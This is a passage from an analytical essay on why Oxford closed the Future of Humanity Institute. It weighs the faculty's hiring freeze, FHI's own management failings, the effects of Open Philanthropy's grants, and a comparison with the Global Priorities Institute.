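More recent complaints concern the donors behind Open Philanthropy. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises an interview with Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. Habryka believes that Dustin Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this sharply limited what Open Philanthropy could fund, because projects had to be obviously safe for his reputation. Habryka has a stake in the argument, since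 he raises money for projects that these limits could affect. If he is right, this is clearer evidence of steering than anything in FHI's record, because the donor's wishes overrode what Open Philanthropy's staff thought worthwhile. But the change came too late to have shaped most of FHI's research.

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how concentrated AI safety funding now is. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *Holden Karnofsky* credits Coefficient Giving with about 60% of the field's external funding. But it puts the organization's 2024 AI safety spending at about $50 million, less than a third of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports. The larger figure also covers security and growing the field, but the gap is wide, so the true share could be quite different from 60%.

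Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their stakes, which may bring in donors large enough to offer researchers a real alternative to Open Philanthropy. But their fortunes depend on Anthropic's success, which makes them awkward funders for researchers who judge whether its systems are safe.

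## Whether outside money contributed to FHI's closure

FHI lost the support of its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, rather than that of the one donor it relied on. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. When Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, FHI had not spent a large part of its biggest grant. Former staff mostly blame the faculty, though some also blame FHI's management. The grants may have worsened the dispute by making FHI bigger than the faculty could manage and giving FHI less reason to keep the faculty happy.

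### From the freeze to the closure

Several former staff told Ough that relations with the faculty worsened after it got a new chair in 2018, the year of Open Philanthropy's largest grant. In 2019 FHI staff listed the dangers to their organisation in a shared document and voted on them. One participant told Ough that many suggested some kind of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. The freeze still came as a shock in late 2020. FHI could not recruit new research scholars, and the few exceptions to the freeze had to be negotiated.

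A hiring freeze is especially damaging to an institute that employs people on short contracts. If all 40 of FHI's staff had been on contracts of two and a half years, 16 contracts would have ended each year. If FHI had extended 30% of them, which is Sandberg's guess at its usual rate, it would have needed about 11 new people a year to stay the same size. With no hiring, it would have shrunk to 12 people in two and a half years without dismissing anyone. Some senior staff stayed much longer, but the actual decline was also fast, and by June 2022 FHI was back to its 2017 size.

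FHI's losses included whole teams and key people. The Governance of AI Program left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, according to Sandberg. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned that August. Tanya Singh, who sometimes worked 22 hours a day to keep FHI running, left in June 2022, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours.

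Senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges and hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. They also discussed leaving the university, but many were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. They held talks about moving to the Faculty of Physics. Staff suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged that plan, but nobody has published evidence of this.

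In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. The university told Bostrom that the controversy over his old email, which broke out in January 2023, was not the reason for the closure. The freeze had begun more than two years before the controversy.

### What happened to the unspent money

Sandberg gives two reasons why so much of the 2018 package went unspent: the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring, and it then imposed the freeze. The dates suggest that the freeze was not enough by itself. The package was for three years from July 2018, and more than two of them had passed by late 2020. Suppose that FHI had planned to hire at an even pace for 36 months, but stopped after 27 and kept everyone it had. Its spending would have been

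share of the money spent = (27²/2 + 9 × 27) / (36²/2) = 94%

So if a large part remained, FHI had probably been hiring too slowly before the freeze, or lost many people after it, or both.

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Oxford seems to have explained what became of the money. Open Philanthropy probably never paid some of it, because it had not committed about £4 million of the package by January 2021. Oxford would have had to return any money it had already received or put it to another use. Open Philanthropy has not revised the published amount since January 2021, so the figure would not reflect a later refund.

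Because part of the package was conditional on successful hiring, the faculty's freeze also stopped FHI from qualifying for more of the grant.

Open Philanthropy kept funding FHI during the freeze. In 2021 it awarded $3.1 million through Oxford for early-career programmes, although FHI could not recruit new research scholars. The money may have kept existing scholars in their posts, or Open Philanthropy may have expected the freeze to end. In November 2021 it paid $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations, this time through Effective Ventures, a charity outside the university.

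FHI's supporters had also set up a charity, partly to support FHI, with Bostrom as its chair, according to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation*. Its trustees included Jaan Tallinn and Nicholas Beckstead, evidently the same Beckstead who investigated Open Philanthropy's main grants to FHI. The supporters incorporated the charity in March 2020, months before the freeze, so they already saw some use for an organisation that Oxford did not control. It never came close to replacing the university as an employer. In the year to March 2022 it spent about £73,000, roughly 2% of what Open Philanthropy had committed to FHI per year under the 2018 package.

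### Oxford's explanation

Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received the same statement. Oxford told Cherwell, a student newspaper, that the decision had been "difficult". In both statements, it praised FHI's contribution but gave no reason for the closure.

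The only specific reason given for the closure comes from Bostrom, who told Ough that the university had said it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. Within four months it announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, which makes the explanation slightly less convincing, though a new lab may need much less administration than FHI did.

Even if Oxford's reason is true, it does not show who was at fault. The faculty might have lacked capacity because it did not want to provide any, because FHI used it up on needless disputes, or because the grants created more work than any philosophy faculty could handle.

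### The case against the faculty

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. One of FHI's administrators invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, that is about 15 hours. The faculty's own administrators must have spent time on many of the same emails.

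The rules also limited whom FHI could hire. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, or anyone without a conventional academic background. Bostrom thought the philosophers' idea of hiring was to replace one teacher of ancient philosophy with another after 40 years.

The clearest example of harm is from the Covid-19 pandemic. Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's forecasting project during the first wave, wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. But the plan involved hiring outside software engineers, and the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened.

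All the former staff Ough interviewed thought the faculty had designed the freeze and related measures to stifle FHI. Their examples are good evidence that the faculty's procedures were slow and burdensome, but much weaker evidence of its motives. The faculty's chair declined an interview, and nobody from the faculty has publicly explained its side in any detail. A faculty that is legally responsible for an institute's employees might also stop the institute from hiring out of caution, particularly if it thinks the institute ignores its rules.

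### The case against FHI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run FHI from 2011, thought it had brought much of the trouble on itself. When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the administrator once a month and found that nearly everything FHI wanted was possible, though sometimes only through a procedure that FHI had not been following. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to help with a visa emergency. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought FHI was right to insist on its intellectual independence but wasted goodwill on unrelated matters.

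The offences Ough lists are minor. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly bill. None of these would justify closing an institute, but an administrator who repeatedly has to fix the same people's mistakes has little reason to do them a favour.

Cotton-Barratt made a broader criticism in his resignation letter. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and prioritized his own research over relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it was well meant but estimated that the letter had set FHI back administratively by about a year. The letter cannot have caused the freeze, which had begun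 months earlier.

Carla Cremer, whose criticism of the field had already caused a dispute about funding, told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and overrode signs that something was wrong. She thought his stubbornness was useful in a philosopher but not in someone running an institute in such a political setting. Cremer also criticizes FHI's research, but Sandberg, a loyal defender of FHI, largely agrees with her on this point. He concedes in FHI's final report that it "did not invest enough in university politics" and several times misjudged how its messages would be received elsewhere in Oxford. He also thinks it partly failed to replace its informal ways of working as it grew.

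This testimony deserves more weight than the complaints about the faculty, because it comes from people criticising an institute they had worked for and, in most cases, admired. The 2019 list of dangers also counts against FHI, because it shows that staff foresaw the problem at least a year before the freeze. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

### How the grants could have made things worse

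Ó hÉigeartaigh found the quarrel well under way six years before Open Philanthropy's first large grant, so the money did not start it, but could have made it harder to settle.

One way was by increasing the administrative work. With contracts of two and a half years, an institute of 12 people has to renew or replace about five a year, and an institute of 40 has to renew or replace 16. FHI became larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Open Philanthropy paid for much of this growth, but its first grant specifically for FHI's administration came about a year after the freeze began. That grant was only 2% of the $20.4 million Open Philanthropy gave in FHI's name, and it did not go to the faculty. The earlier grants may have included charges for Oxford's overheads, so 2% probably understates the funder's spending on administration. Even so, the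 2018 package mainly funded research and training programmes, all of which needed somebody to process the appointments.

Open Philanthropy's money also made FHI's income less dependent on the opinion of other academics. Earlier, when money was short, FHI's researchers had to satisfy conventional funders and the faculty members on appointment panels. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Open Philanthropy valued such ideas too, so FHI could neglect journal papers and still grow. But FHI needed the faculty's good opinion as much as before in order to hire.

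It is hard to say whether FHI would have lasted longer without the grants. At a pub gathering that former staff call FHI's wake, Toby Ord said its death had been "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. If so, FHI might have closed even without the grants. It might also have closed sooner, because its reserves were so small before the 2017 grant.

### The approach to the vice-chancellor

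At some point FHI asked Open Philanthropy to suggest to Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, that FHI should have more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that Oxford did not welcome this. Ough's account appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that Open Philanthropy funds. Because the story is mildly embarrassing to Open Philanthropy, that connection makes it slightly more credible, if anything.

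Ough's account, though, gives no date, does not name his sources for the episode and does not describe what Open Philanthropy said. He recounts it after the freeze and before Cotton-Barratt's resignation. If the events happened in that order, the approach was a response to the freeze and not its cause.

The approach might have backfired. The faculty would have learned that FHI had gone over its head with a donor's help. Universities also have to guard against donors who want a say in running them, so even an official who thought FHI deserved more freedom might have been reluctant to grant it at a donor's request. And unless the vice-chancellor moved FHI out of the faculty, the people it had tried to bypass would still be handling its contracts.

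FHI had some reason to try using Open Philanthropy's money as leverage, since it had been arguing with the faculty for years and the donation was the largest the faculty had ever received. But the money was for FHI's programmes, and the faculty could not spend it on, for example, a post in ancient philosophy. A threat to withdraw such money is weak when the host regards the institute as a burden, because the host would also be rid of the institute.

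### The Global Priorities Institute

Open Philanthropy also funded the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in the same faculty as FHI in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, and later shared a building with FHI. This support included £2.4 million for operational costs sometime after February 2023. If large outside grants were enough to ruin an institute's relations with the faculty, GPI should have had the same trouble as FHI.

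A former FHI employee recalled that GPI kept hiring after FHI had to stop, so neither the pandemic nor a general objection to Open Philanthropy's money is likely to have caused FHI's hiring freeze.

| | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2005–2024 | 2018–2025 |
| Main fields | Existential risk, AI, biosecurity and other long-term questions | Philosophy, economics and psychology |
| Hiring after 2020 | Frozen, with some exceptions | Continued |
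| Reason for closure | Lack of capacity to manage it, according to Bostrom | None given publicly |

The most obvious difference is that the Global Priorities Institute was more conventional than FHI. It published widely in peer-reviewed journals, held 20 academic workshops and ran two series of memorial lectures. Young economists from its predoctoral programme went on to universities such as Stanford and MIT. Ough describes the institute as "less zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. The faculty could apparently accept an institute with the same funder as FHI if its work looked more like their own.

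The comparison does not entirely rule out the grants as a contributing cause of FHI's closure. The £2.4 million was about a quarter of what Open Philanthropy had committed to FHI in the 2018 package. If GPI was also much smaller, its experience does not show how the faculty would have treated an institute of 40 people that had behaved better than FHI.

GPI's closure weakens the comparison further. In a book published in 2025, Ough pointed out that GPI had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI, and gave no reason on its website. Its outgoing director had earlier said that funding was less plentiful than before, but denied that money was the main reason for cutting back one of its programmes. If GPI closed because donors lost interest, the contrast with FHI still holds. If it closed because the faculty withdrew support, the complaint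 that the faculty was hostile to this kind of research becomes more plausible, because GPI had done much of what FHI's critics thought FHI should have done.

### What Open Philanthropy could not buy

FHI's researchers were university employees, so Open Philanthropy could promise their salaries for years ahead, but only Oxford could give them contracts. A donor could almost single-handedly fix the shortage of money FHI had before 2017. By late 2020 FHI lacked permission to hire, which more money for research posts could not change.

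A funder in this position can ask the host to agree to hiring terms before it announces a grant, when the host has the most reason to bargain. It can also pay for administrators in the faculty as well as researchers in the institute. At FHI, this would have tested whether administrative capacity was the real obstacle. Open Philanthropy may have tried either in private, but there is no public sign that it did.

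Donors can also fund work outside the university. The governance team's survival suggests that the subject and the people working on it did not need Oxford's administration, though they may have benefited from Oxford's name early on. By 2025 Ord and William MacAskill were working at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no affiliation to the university, so a donor can pay for another researcher there without the approval of the Faculty of Philosophy.
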